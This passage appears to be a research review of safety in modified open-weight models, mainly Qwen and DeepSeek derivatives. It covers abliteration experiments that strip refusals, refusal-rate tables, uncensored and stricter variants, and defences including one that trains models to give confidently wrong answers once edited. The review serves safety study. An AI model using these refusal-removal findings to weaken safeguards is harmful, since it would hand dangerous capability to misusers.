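On the eight questions from the original research, the open models gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00 after fine-tuning on insecure code, which had clearly affected GPT-4o. The rate after fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice was 0.18. Insecure code did make the open models more discriminatory on the larger set of prompts. Comparison with GPT-4o is difficult because Domingues and colleagues did not train it, so differences in training could explain the gap as easily as differences between models.

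Their results for the control models are more relevant to ordinary users. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers, and these copies hardly deteriorated. This seems to conflict with the collapse of refusals after 100 Alpaca examples, but the experiments used different data, training settings and measures. Bad examples are the more likely cause of broad misbehaviour, but even good examples can weaken refusals. A developer who trains a Qwen model on customer-service logs full of wrong advice could have both problems.

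### From a few models to 150,000

Han and Takahashi tested eight of the roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, and only three of the eight were ordinary fine-tunes. Three models are enough to show that ordinary fine-tuning is sometimes accompanied by a loss of safety and sometimes by a gain, but too few to show how often either happens.

How the models were chosen matters more than how few there were. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented derivatives, whose makers may also have been more careful, and this could make the typical derivative look safer than it is. They also deliberately included models with weakened safeguards, which pushes the averages the other way. They state that their averages describe only the models they studied, not the whole hub.

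*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) instead counted which model families, fine-tuning methods and datasets were most common on Hugging Face, then used those to train its own models. This represents common practice better, but leaves out whatever individual makers do differently or don't document.

Even when the training method is known, a fine-tuned model's safety can depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied among five models fine-tuned in similar ways on the same data. A code model that lost 13.5 points might have lost more or less if its maker had rerun the training.

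A random sample of about 400 derivatives would be enough to estimate, to within roughly five percentage points, the share that lost safety, whether the hub held 150,000 or a million. Running the audit's 5,000 scoring prompts on each would produce about two million answers, plus those from the parent models. A second sample weighted by downloads would better reflect what people use, since most derivatives have few users. Nobody appears to have published either kind of sample for Qwen.

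## Figures published by the makers of modified versions

For most modified versions, the only safety figures come from their makers, and many makers publish none. These figures are weaker evidence than outside tests because the maker chose the questions and the judge and decided whether to release the result. They are still worth examining because many of these models have not been tested by anyone else. Makers also sometimes test rivals' models, which they have no reason to favor.

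### Claims about uncensored versions

A model card is the page on a hub where a maker describes a model. Makers of uncensored versions typically claim on the card that the model no longer refuses and is as capable as its parent.

Some makers publish no figures to support their claims. In 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie released a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and stated on its web page that its refusals were gone. According to Tom's Hardware, he removed them with an automatic tool but set a limit at harm to oneself or others. On his lawyer's advice, he also described the model as not designed to give dangerous instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that the model's real limits are unclear and that he planned to do benchmarking, among other steps, before the next version.

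When a model card does give a number, it is usually a count of refusals on a small set of harmful prompts, often about a hundred. Even a set this small can be informative, since a model that refuses none of 100 prompts probably has a true refusal rate below 3% on similar prompts. However, the maker may have used the same public prompts to remove the refusals, an overlap that Sokhansanj avoided by using new prompts. The model may also still refuse other kinds of requests.

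Makers often count refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. This method counts disclaimers as refusals, and nonsense and evasive answers as compliance, so a model card that reports no refusals doesn't show that the answers are useful. When makers claim that a modified model is as capable as the original, they often rely on general exams, which can miss losses such as the drop in truthfulness that an independent experimenter measured in a popular modified copy of Qwen3.5-27B.

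### Stricter versions of R1

Some makers retrain a model to refuse more. In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of the full R1. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part. According to *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025), the makers claim that it blocks nearly 100% of 14 common kinds of threat and has over 40% success against jailbreaks such as role-play and encoded requests. They also claim that its scores for knowledge, mathematics and counterfactual writing are within 1% of R1's.

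If the 40% is the share of jailbreaks the model resists, more than half may still get through. The size of the improvement over R1 is also unclear, because Jackson gives no score for R1 on the same jailbreaks. The makers claim only that the new model beats R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in "security defense capability", a term Jackson's article does not define.

The near-total blocking rate covers more than dangerous requests. The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports that Huawei claimed nearly 100% success in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Chinese regulators require public AI services to reflect "socialist values", so the model's makers count such blocking as safety, though many users elsewhere would call it censorship. Readers cannot tell from a single blocking rate how much of the improvement concerns crime or weapons.

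Neither article reports how often DeepSeek-R1-Safe refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would block every threat, and mathematics tests would not reveal milder over-refusal because mathematics questions rarely prompt a refusal. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), which describes a similar project, reports that retraining DeepSeek's distilled models for safety increased refusals of unsafe requests at every model size. Refusals of safe requests also rose slightly, while scores on mathematics, science, programming and TruthfulQA stayed level or improved a little.

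These figures also come from the makers, but they include a drawback that a maker might prefer to leave out. No outside test of DeepSeek-R1-Safe appears to have been published, although its weights are public. Its size is probably one reason, as with uncensored versions of the full R1.

### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship discourages and called the result R1 1776. *R1dacted* (2025), an academic study of censorship in R1, describes how Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

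Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test of over 1,000 prompts, in which human annotators and judge models checked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity claims that the model is fully uncensored on the subjects tested and reasons as well as R1. The card gives no results for harmful requests, such as weapons or fraud, so it does not show whether the model kept R1's other refusals. *R1dacted* also describes R1 1776 as uncensored and equally capable, but it apparently relies on Perplexity's own evaluation, so it does not independently confirm these claims.

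Microsoft partly checked Perplexity's claim about R1 1776 when it made its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who worked on MAI-DS-R1, tested all three models on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 tends to block. R1 1776 answered 99.1% of them and MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%. They report that MAI-DS-R1 did 2.2 times as well as R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. Microsoft had no commercial reason to flatter Perplexity, so its figure for R1 1776 is better evidence than Perplexity's own claim.

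Microsoft's criticisms of R1 1776 should be treated with more caution because they favour its own model. Hassan and colleagues rated R1 1776's answers as less satisfactory and attributed this to a templated style. Microsoft also reports in its model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a mathematics test in Chinese. This conflicts with Perplexity's claim that the retraining did not affect reasoning, but Perplexity may not have used that test.

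Hassan and colleagues also gave all three models 320 requests from HarmBench and used a classifier to grade the written reasoning and the final answers separately. They report that MAI-DS-R1 cut the overall rate of harmful output by more than half. Their written findings compare MAI-DS-R1 with each of the other two models but do not compare R1 1776 with R1, so they do not show whether Perplexity's retraining weakened other refusals.

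In the examples they published, R1 and R1 1776 both answered requests about car theft and a romance scam, while MAI-DS-R1 declined them. R1 1776's tendency to answer such requests may therefore come from R1, but there are only a few examples, and a competitor chose them.

Microsoft loosened political refusals and tightened others in the same model, MAI-DS-R1, by training it on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and appropriate refusals. This result does not show how training only on political topics, as Perplexity apparently did, affects a model's other refusals.

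### Censorship returned in a compressed copy

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent test of R1 1776. It covers the 70-billion-parameter version, which is based on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, so the results may not apply to the full-size R1 1776.

The researchers' program gets a model to name sensitive topics and uses each answer to find more, rather than using a fixed list of questions. It then has the model write six requests about each topic and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least half the time. The researchers checked this on a model whose safety training data is public, and the method found 83% of the 36 topics in that data.

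The quantized copy of R1 1776, stored at 8 bits per number, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan and human rights, that the 16-bit copy did not refuse. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and declined. DeepSeek's distilled model also skipped its reasoning in nearly all of its refusals, which suggests that the original model's behaviour had returned.

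Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's paid service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the quantized version, although the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity's original claims may have been accurate for the unquantized version, but customers weren't using it. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The study does not establish why quantization brought the refusals back. Perplexity's retraining may have changed the weights only slightly, in which case rounding them to 8 bits could have undone some of the changes. A maker's result for an unquantized model may not apply to the quantized copies that people run at home.

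The 8-bit copy is also the best evidence about R1 1776's refusals outside politics. It still refused all but four of about 20 kinds of request, including those about weapons, fraud and self-harm. The four it answered were about drug use, academic dishonesty, workplace issues and environmental destruction. Meta's unmodified Llama 3.3 also answered these four, while DeepSeek's distilled model refused every kind.

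Most of the other refusals therefore seem to have survived. However, quantization had brought back the political refusals in this copy, and it could have brought back others too. The main comparison does not list results outside politics for the 16-bit copy, so the effect of Perplexity's retraining alone is unclear.

### Qwen without political refusals

Several companies have tried to remove political restrictions from Qwen. Their figures are harder to interpret than refusal counts because a model can answer a political question and still mislead. When CBS News reporters asked Qwen whether China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs, it replied that there are none, which a refusal count would treat as a normal answer (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*).

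The same report covers Hirundo, an Israeli start-up that documented such answers and was preparing to publish a "Westernized" version of Qwen in 2026. Hirundo claims it can remove the bias through a kind of "AI brain surgery". No independent test of its modified Qwen appears to have been published.

Nous Research, an AI laboratory in Texas, has published figures for a similar project, Arete-27B, a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% in the laboratory's own evaluation, about the same rate as the Western models it tested. *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, a Russian-language news article, reports that the test used 803 prompts in seven categories. That is a drop from about 177 answers to about eight,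 which is far too large to be chance.

Factual accuracy improved less, from 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. By the laboratory's measures, the new model almost never repeats propaganda but is still moderately accurate at best. The categories include ideology, free markets and democracy, and Nous Research describes its aim as reinforcing Western values, so some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with the laboratory's opinions.

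Nous Research retrained the model on about 52.8 million tokens (short pieces of text), going through them twice, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training. It concludes that the censorship was shallow and that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." That reasoning also applies to safety refusals, but neither article gives before-and-after figures for harmful requests. According to Cybernews, the laboratory also found that the model kept its ability to carry out tasks, which is another self-reported result.

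In *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), Multiverse Computing claims to have found and removed the weights behind political restrictions in both models while leaving refusals of harmful requests intact. It tested the models on an internal benchmark that mixes jailbreaks, sensitive subjects and Chinese political questions, and reports that response rates moved closer to those of Western models such as Llama 3.3.

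The announcement gives no separate refusal rate for harmful requests, so readers cannot check whether the model still refuses them. It also promises full answers "on any topic", which seems to conflict with its claim that the safeguards remain. Removing some kinds of refusal while keeping others is plausible, since Joad and colleagues found separate refusal directions. But the effects of those directions overlapped, so a maker needs to measure each kind of refusal before and after the change.

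Multiverse Computing publishes ability scores for its modified Qwen3.6-27B. The modified model scored higher than the original on τ²-bench, a test of AI agents (94.44 versus 93.57), but lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions (55.07 versus 58.53), and on a programming test (79.47 versus 82.01). These losses are small, but the company advertises the same level of accuracy as the original.

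### Hirundo's bias figures

Earlier, in January 2025, Hirundo published a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with less bias about race, nationality and gender. The company's figures come from BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. A lower score means less bias.

| Bias (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled model | After Hirundo's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17.0 | 32.5 | 7.8 |
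| Nationality | 29.0 | 50.3 | 15.3 |
| Gender | 25.6 | 39.3 | 13.2 |

By these figures, distillation made the bias considerably worse, and Hirundo's change reduced it to about half the level of the original Llama. Hirundo (2025) advertises a reduction of up to 76%, which is the figure for race, the largest of the three.

The company also reports that accuracy on a logic test was 42.5% before modification and 42.6% after. Its other measure of ability is perplexity on TruthfulQA, which went from 9.8 to 9.9. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so this score does not show whether the model's answers remained truthful.

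The press release gives no refusal rates. Changes aimed at one behaviour can affect others, as *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found for optimism and confidence, so Hirundo's model could have become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. The bias scores also need checking. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to settle the answer, so the right response is to say that. A model that gave this response too often could look less biased while missing answers that the text does support.

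## Controlled experiments that remove refusals from the same model

A downloaded derivative may combine several undocumented changes, so researchers who test it cannot tell which one altered its behaviour. In a controlled experiment, they make one known change to an original release, then test both versions with the same prompts, settings and judge. A consistent difference between the two must then come from that change.

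Some abliteration tools try many possible edits and keep the best, so a second run on the same model can produce a different result. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* repeated ten of its edits from a different random starting point and estimated that the refusal rate of a single edited model varies by about 9 percentage points from run to run. A 10-point difference between two models that were each edited once is therefore weak evidence that one resists abliteration better.

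### Four tools and sixteen models

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four published tools for removing refusals on sixteen chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models included Qwen2.5-7B, two Qwen3 models and an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, but none of the distilled R1 models. Only one tool ran on all sixteen. Young measured the remaining refusals for eight models, all edited with that tool, and changes in ability for three.

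The study reports refusal rates only for the edited models, so it doesn't show how many refusals the edit removed. The first column below comes from searching responses to 100 harmful prompts for stock refusal phrases. The other two columns come from a separate set of 150 prompts per model. Young scored the responses with both the phrase search and a classifier trained to tell refusals from disclaimers.

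| Abliterated model | Refused, 100 prompts (phrases) | Refused, 150 prompts (phrases) | Refused, 150 prompts (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16% | 44.7% | 15.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | not tested | not tested |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
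| StableLM-2-12B | 54% | not tested | not tested |

The phrase search counted half of the edited Qwen2.5-7B's answers as refusals, which makes it look like one of the hardest models to remove refusals from. The classifier found no refusals in its answers to the second set, so the phrase search was apparently counting cautionary wording that remained after the edit. DeepSeek-7B had tied for second-fewest refusals in the first test, but it kept the most according to the classifier. Nobody checked either method against human labels, so the order of the models is uncertain.

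The table shows no sign that Chinese models as a group lose their refusals more easily than Western ones. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by one prompt in the first column, where the small number of prompts gives most figures a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Zephyr's low figure is weak evidence about abliteration, because its developers trained it without an explicit focus on safety and the model may have refused few requests before abliteration.

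Young also measured how far each edit shifted the model's probabilities for the first word of its answers to harmless prompts. On this scale 0 means no change, and Young treats anything above 1 as a significant shift. The shift was smallest for DeepSeek-7B (0.043), followed by Llama-3.1-8B (0.056), Qwen3-8B (0.210) and Qwen2.5-7B (1.646). The edit to Qwen2.5-7B was effective, but it may have changed the model's behaviour on ordinary requests more than the other edits did.

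Young compared the abilities of DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, before and after removing refusals. This comparison included no Qwen model. General knowledge scores on MMLU fell by 0.01 to 1.56 points, depending on the model and tool. Changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, both for Yi-1.5-9B with different tools. DeepSeek-7B lost 0.23 to 4.47 points in mathematics, and Mistral-7B lost less than one. Only the losses of 4.47 and 18.81 clearly exceed the test's margin of error.

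Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the models. An imprecise edit is at least as likely to explain the loss of mathematical ability, since two other tools barely affected Yi's math performance.

### Older and newer releases

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a later experiment by the same researcher, supplies the missing "before" figures. It covers an older and a newer model from each of four families, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. The experiment edited each of the ten models in four or five ways under the same search budget. The WildGuard classifier then labelled the models' answers to 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing.

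| Model | Refused before editing | Refused after editing (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 4.7% to 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% to 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% to 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% to 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 26.6% to 73.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% to 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% to 33.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% to 68.3% |
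| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% to 32.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% to 28.5% |

The number of refusals removed depended heavily on the kind of edit. On Gemma-4-31B, one edit removed nearly every refusal and another removed none, so a tester who tried only one method could have concluded that the model was either defenceless against such edits or immune to them. For every model except Gemma-2-27B, at least one edit brought the refusal rate below 20%.

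Before editing, the newer Qwen models refused more than the older ones, by 13.1 points in the larger pair and 16.4 in the smaller. They also refused more after most of the edits. However, the edits that target refusal directions reduced refusals by about as much, on average, in the newer models as in the older ones.

Before editing, most of the larger pair's difference in refusals came from requests for malicious code. Qwen3.8-27B refused 43.2 points more of these than Qwen2.5-32B, but only 5.3 points more of the prompts from public safety tests. Alibaba had apparently trained the newer model to decline malicious-code requests, which the older one often answered. Editing reduced the newer model's lead on these requests to between 7.5 and 9.4 points, depending on the class of edit. The malicious-code prompts are the researcher's own collection, so this result needs confirmation on other prompts.

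The experiment included no DeepSeek model. The four larger pairs had one run per edit, and the estimate of run-to-run variation comes from the two small Qwen models. That variation could produce differences of up to about 26 points between two separately edited models.

### Safety built in during pretraining

The experiments so far compare finished models whose developers trained them in different and mostly undisclosed ways. Agnihotri and colleagues could vary the safety training itself because another team had published several versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that have the same design but different pretraining data.

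The researchers tested six versions of one model, each trained on different data, along with the standard SmolLM2, Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4. One version learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier had rated safe. A third also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material. Of the other three, one added refusal dialogues, another added metatags, which label text as harmful or safe, and the last combined everything. The researchers suppressed the refusal direction in each model while it was running, without changing the stored weights. They gave all twenty systems, original and edited, 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

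Before the edit, the version with rewritten passages refused more harmful prompts than any other SmolLM2 version, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding metatags or refusal dialogues reduced the loss, and the refusal rate of the version that combined every method barely changed. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. A model's refusal rate before the edit was therefore a poor predictor of how well its refusals would last.

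Agnihotri and colleagues infer that varied safety data spreads the relevant signals through the network, so one edit cannot reach them all. They also conclude that safety training based only on refusals is the most fragile. The evidence for this is indirect, because no SmolLM2 version had refusal dialogues as its only safety measure. The study tested the full recipe against only one fixed edit on a very small model, and a stronger search might have found an edit that worked.

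Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals of the ordinary models, while Qwen3 lost none, probably because the edit failed and not because Qwen3 is more resistant. The team calculated the refusal direction differently from Arditi and colleagues, and the team's method may have missed Qwen3's. Young found that an abliterated Qwen3-8B refused only 25 of 100 prompts, by a count that tends to overstate refusals, and two of the defence studies described below also removed refusals from Qwen3-14B.

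The same researchers asked models to label their own answers as refusals or compliance. Qwen3 labelled all or nearly all of its answers to harmful requests as refusals, which the stronger outside judge did not confirm. Several models were also worse at recognising refusals in edited versions. Operators therefore cannot rely on a modified model's self-assessment to detect that its safeguards are gone.

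### How laboratory edits compare with downloaded versions

The experiments support Sokhansanj's view that the technique used to uncensor a model matters a great deal. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, different edits to the same model left refusal rates 25 to 90 points apart. A mixed set of downloaded models could not establish the effect of technique, because the parent models also differ.

Four of the eight public versions in that study refused less often than the study's own best edit of the same model. On Qwen3.8-27B, refusal rates were 1.4% for the most compliant public version and 14.0% for the best laboratory edit. On Olmo-3.1-32B, they were 0.7% and 10.8%. These four public versions also departed further from the original models' usual answers, but kept nearly all of their measured ability.

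This is probably due to both the experiment's rules and which models people choose to upload to the hub. The study allowed 100 attempts per edit and rejected any version that behaved too differently on harmless prompts. Hobbyists don't have these limits, and they have little reason to upload a failure. Laboratory figures are a better guide to what an ordinary attempt achieves, while tests of popular downloads are closer to what a user will get.

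Selection could also explain why mathematics scores fell by 18.81 points in the laboratory but showed no similar loss in tests of popular downloads. General knowledge usually survived in both the laboratory studies and those tests. Neither laboratory study measured truthfulness, so they cannot confirm the drop in truthfulness that an independent experimenter found in two edited copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

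Qwen derivatives were among the most compliant models that Sokhansanj tested, but Qwen models ranked in the middle in the controlled experiments. Their rank there changed with the edit and the counting method. Sokhansanj's result may have more to do with which Qwen versions people chose to upload to the hub than with a weakness in Qwen's own training.

### Defences that try to keep refusals in place

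Researchers have also tried to make models harder to abliterate. One approach trains a model to give long, explained refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many words. According to the summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, abliteration cut refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80% in unprotected models.

Other defences hide the refusal signal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) plants a false one in the weights, so that an abliteration tool removes the decoy instead of the real mechanism. It needs only a small set of prompts and no retraining. It cut one automated attack's success rate on a Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%, but an attacker who adapted to the decoy reached 65%. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) scrambles the signal and corrects the later parts of the network that use it. This raised refusals after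 abliteration by only 2.16 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. On a Gemma model it raised them by 14.70 points, but reduced the model's usefulness more.

Some earlier defences have failed against simple attacks. For example, an attacker with 96 attempts at a basic abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time against several defences meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison. The team, at the bank JPMorgan Chase, tested its own defence and six published ones against five attacks, on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth writes the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. INSEP retrains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction, which leaves an abliteration tool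 little difference to measure. Further training goals keep the model's answers the same.

Truong's defence had the lowest average harm on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 53% of that model's answers addressed the question, so ranking by harm alone would have put the wrong defence first. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers: one minus the harm score, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of general knowledge that the model keeps. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP scored 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the unprotected model and 0.42 for Truong's version.

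Every defence except INSEP scored below the unprotected model on at least one of the eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ReFAT defence raised average harm from 0.50 to 0.70. On Qwen3-14B, INSEP scored 0.83, the next-best defence 0.57 and the unprotected model 0.34. A defence that works on one model family can therefore fail or increase harm on another, so a developer would have to test it on each new release.

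INSEP's lead is tentative because Brugere and colleagues designed the defence, the scoring formula and the contest. The attackers mostly estimated the refusal direction from prompts that overlap with INSEP's training data, and none searched for a new direction tuned to the protected model. Brugere's team did not test harmful fine-tuning and released no protected models for others to attack.

### A defence that corrupts the answers

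*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained models to behave normally as released but to give fluent, confident and wrong instructions once someone has removed their refusals. This is meant to make the modified model untrustworthy, since acting on any answer is risky if many contain a serious error and nothing marks which ones.

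The training repeatedly simulates abliteration and rewards false answers only in that state, while separate goals preserve the unedited model's refusals and harmless answers. To test this, Russinovich first taught Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase. After training with simulated abliteration, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before real abliteration and 99.98% after. A copy trained in the ordinary way produced it in 78.31% of answers before abliteration and 0.14% after.

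The main test put hazardous chemical and biological requests to eight models, five of them from Alibaba. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checked the answers for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make the procedure fail. The table gives the share of answers with such a flaw after Russinovich removed the refusals from both versions.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
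| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |

The smallest model missed the study's 40% threshold for success. The other four Qwen models and all three non-Qwen models met it, with flaws in 51 to 90% of answers. As released, the protected models had refusal rates within two points of the originals, and their mathematics scores fell by at most two points.

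The size of the effect depends on the judge. A specialist in chemical and biological hazards confirmed 85.7% of GPT-4.1's fatal verdicts in a sample, but also found flaws in many answers that GPT-4.1 had passed, both with and without the defence. Adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated gain from the defence.

An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 answers per request, this recovered a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The gap is large, though only 24 requests were tested per model. Retraining the Qwen3-14B model with refusals removed on another uncensored model's answers cut its flaw rate from 83.4% to 29.5%. Prompts that jailbreak the unedited model do not trigger the false answers.

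The defence also fails once a copy of the same model without it is public, because an attacker can remove the refusals from that copy instead. It therefore cannot protect any Qwen or DeepSeek model already on the hub. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have to build it into a new model before release, and the Qwen results show only what might have happened if Alibaba had done so.

False instructions can themselves be dangerous. Reviewers judged 6.9% of a sample of the protected models' answers potentially more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected models. Someone who downloads an abliterated version for fiction or security work could receive these errors without knowing that the original model had such a defence. Russinovich therefore calls for a warning on the model card.

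Ordinary safety tests would also miss the defence, because the stripped models score as almost completely uncensored on a classifier that measures only compliance. Russinovich has not released any of the protected models, so outside researchers cannot yet repeat the attacks on the same weights.

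## Capability tests with refusals removed

Most of the experiments so far counted refusals, which shows how readily a modified model answers but not whether its answers would help someone trying to misuse it. In capability tests, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that often refuses can look less capable than it is.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120B, one of the company's open-weight models, on written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed its refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored above 20%, the rough baseline for human experts. The researchers attribute the gains partly to the lost refusals and partly to greater skill.

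Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP avoid most refusals but, as noted earlier, measure only knowledge and not compliance.

### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by its compliance rate on openly dangerous questions. They call the product the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is this product after safeguards are removed minus the product before.

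The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly, and that removing its refusals does not change this.

| Invented model | Knowledge | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 60% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Refusals removed | 60% | 95% | 0.57 |

The safety gap is 0.57 − 0.06 = 0.51. A tester who looked only at the released model would expect useful answers to about 6 of 100 dangerous questions, while someone using the version with refusals removed could expect about 57.

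Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model is equally willing to answer questions it knows and questions it doesn't. That may be wrong, but it matters little here. If the model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and responds to 10, at most 10 of its responses are correct. If it responds to 95, between 55 and 60 are correct. The difference in correct responses is therefore between 45 and 60.

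Guessing distorts the result more. WMDP offers four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A model that could answer about 47% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 60%. Using 47% instead of 60% shrinks the gap in the invented example from 0.51 to about 0.40. The toolkit does not make this correction. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that WMDP's questions are harmless, so the product will be too high if models do worse on dangerous ones.

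### Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in five sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed safeguards by abliteration and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and also fine-tuned copies on harmless data. They wrote 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks with the help of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. They tested general ability with 100 trivia questions.

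The table gives the biology scores before and after abliteration. The gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Knowledge | Compliance | Trivia | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 87% → 82% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 93% → 93% | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 95% → 94% | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 |
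| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 97% → 97% | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 |

Abliteration raised compliance to between 92% and 100% and barely changed trivia scores, which fell by more than one percentage point only in the smallest of these models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the 72-billion-parameter model's compliance to 92% but cut its trivia score from 97% to 89%.

The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models grow. In Qwen models, it widens up to 32 billion parameters and then levels off. The chemistry and cyber gaps also stop growing at that size, at about 0.5. In the Llama family, the biology gap after harmful fine-tuning rises from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, with a dip at 70 billion parameters.

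A wide gap also partly reflects good original safeguards. The gap was 0.55 larger for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. About 0.34 of that difference came from the larger model refusing more before the edit, and 0.21 from its stripped version being more capable. The product after removal is a better measure of what a misuser could get. It rises with model size throughout the table, though barely at the largest sizes.

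As released, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, already complied with 74% of the biology questions, so there was little refusal to remove. Abliteration failed on it, and harmful fine-tuning made it less compliant and less knowledgeable, which gives a negative gap of about −0.15. The model was weak and its refusals hid almost no capability, so the negative gap does not mean that the original was dangerous and the modified version safe.

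Fine-tuning on 50 safe examples also raised compliance with the biology questions, from 43% to 94% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 21% to 97% in the largest. Many of the examples were refusals of harmful requests, so their content cannot explain the increase. The toolkit tunes its training settings automatically, and gentler training might do less damage. Training on 1,000 safe examples also reduced the largest Qwen's abilities more than abliteration did, with its trivia score falling from 97% to 84% and its cyber knowledge score from 63% to 54%.

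The results cover knowledge and willingness in models from 2024, but not the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. They include no DeepSeek model. The toolkit can modify models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters, so it can't modify the full R1.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

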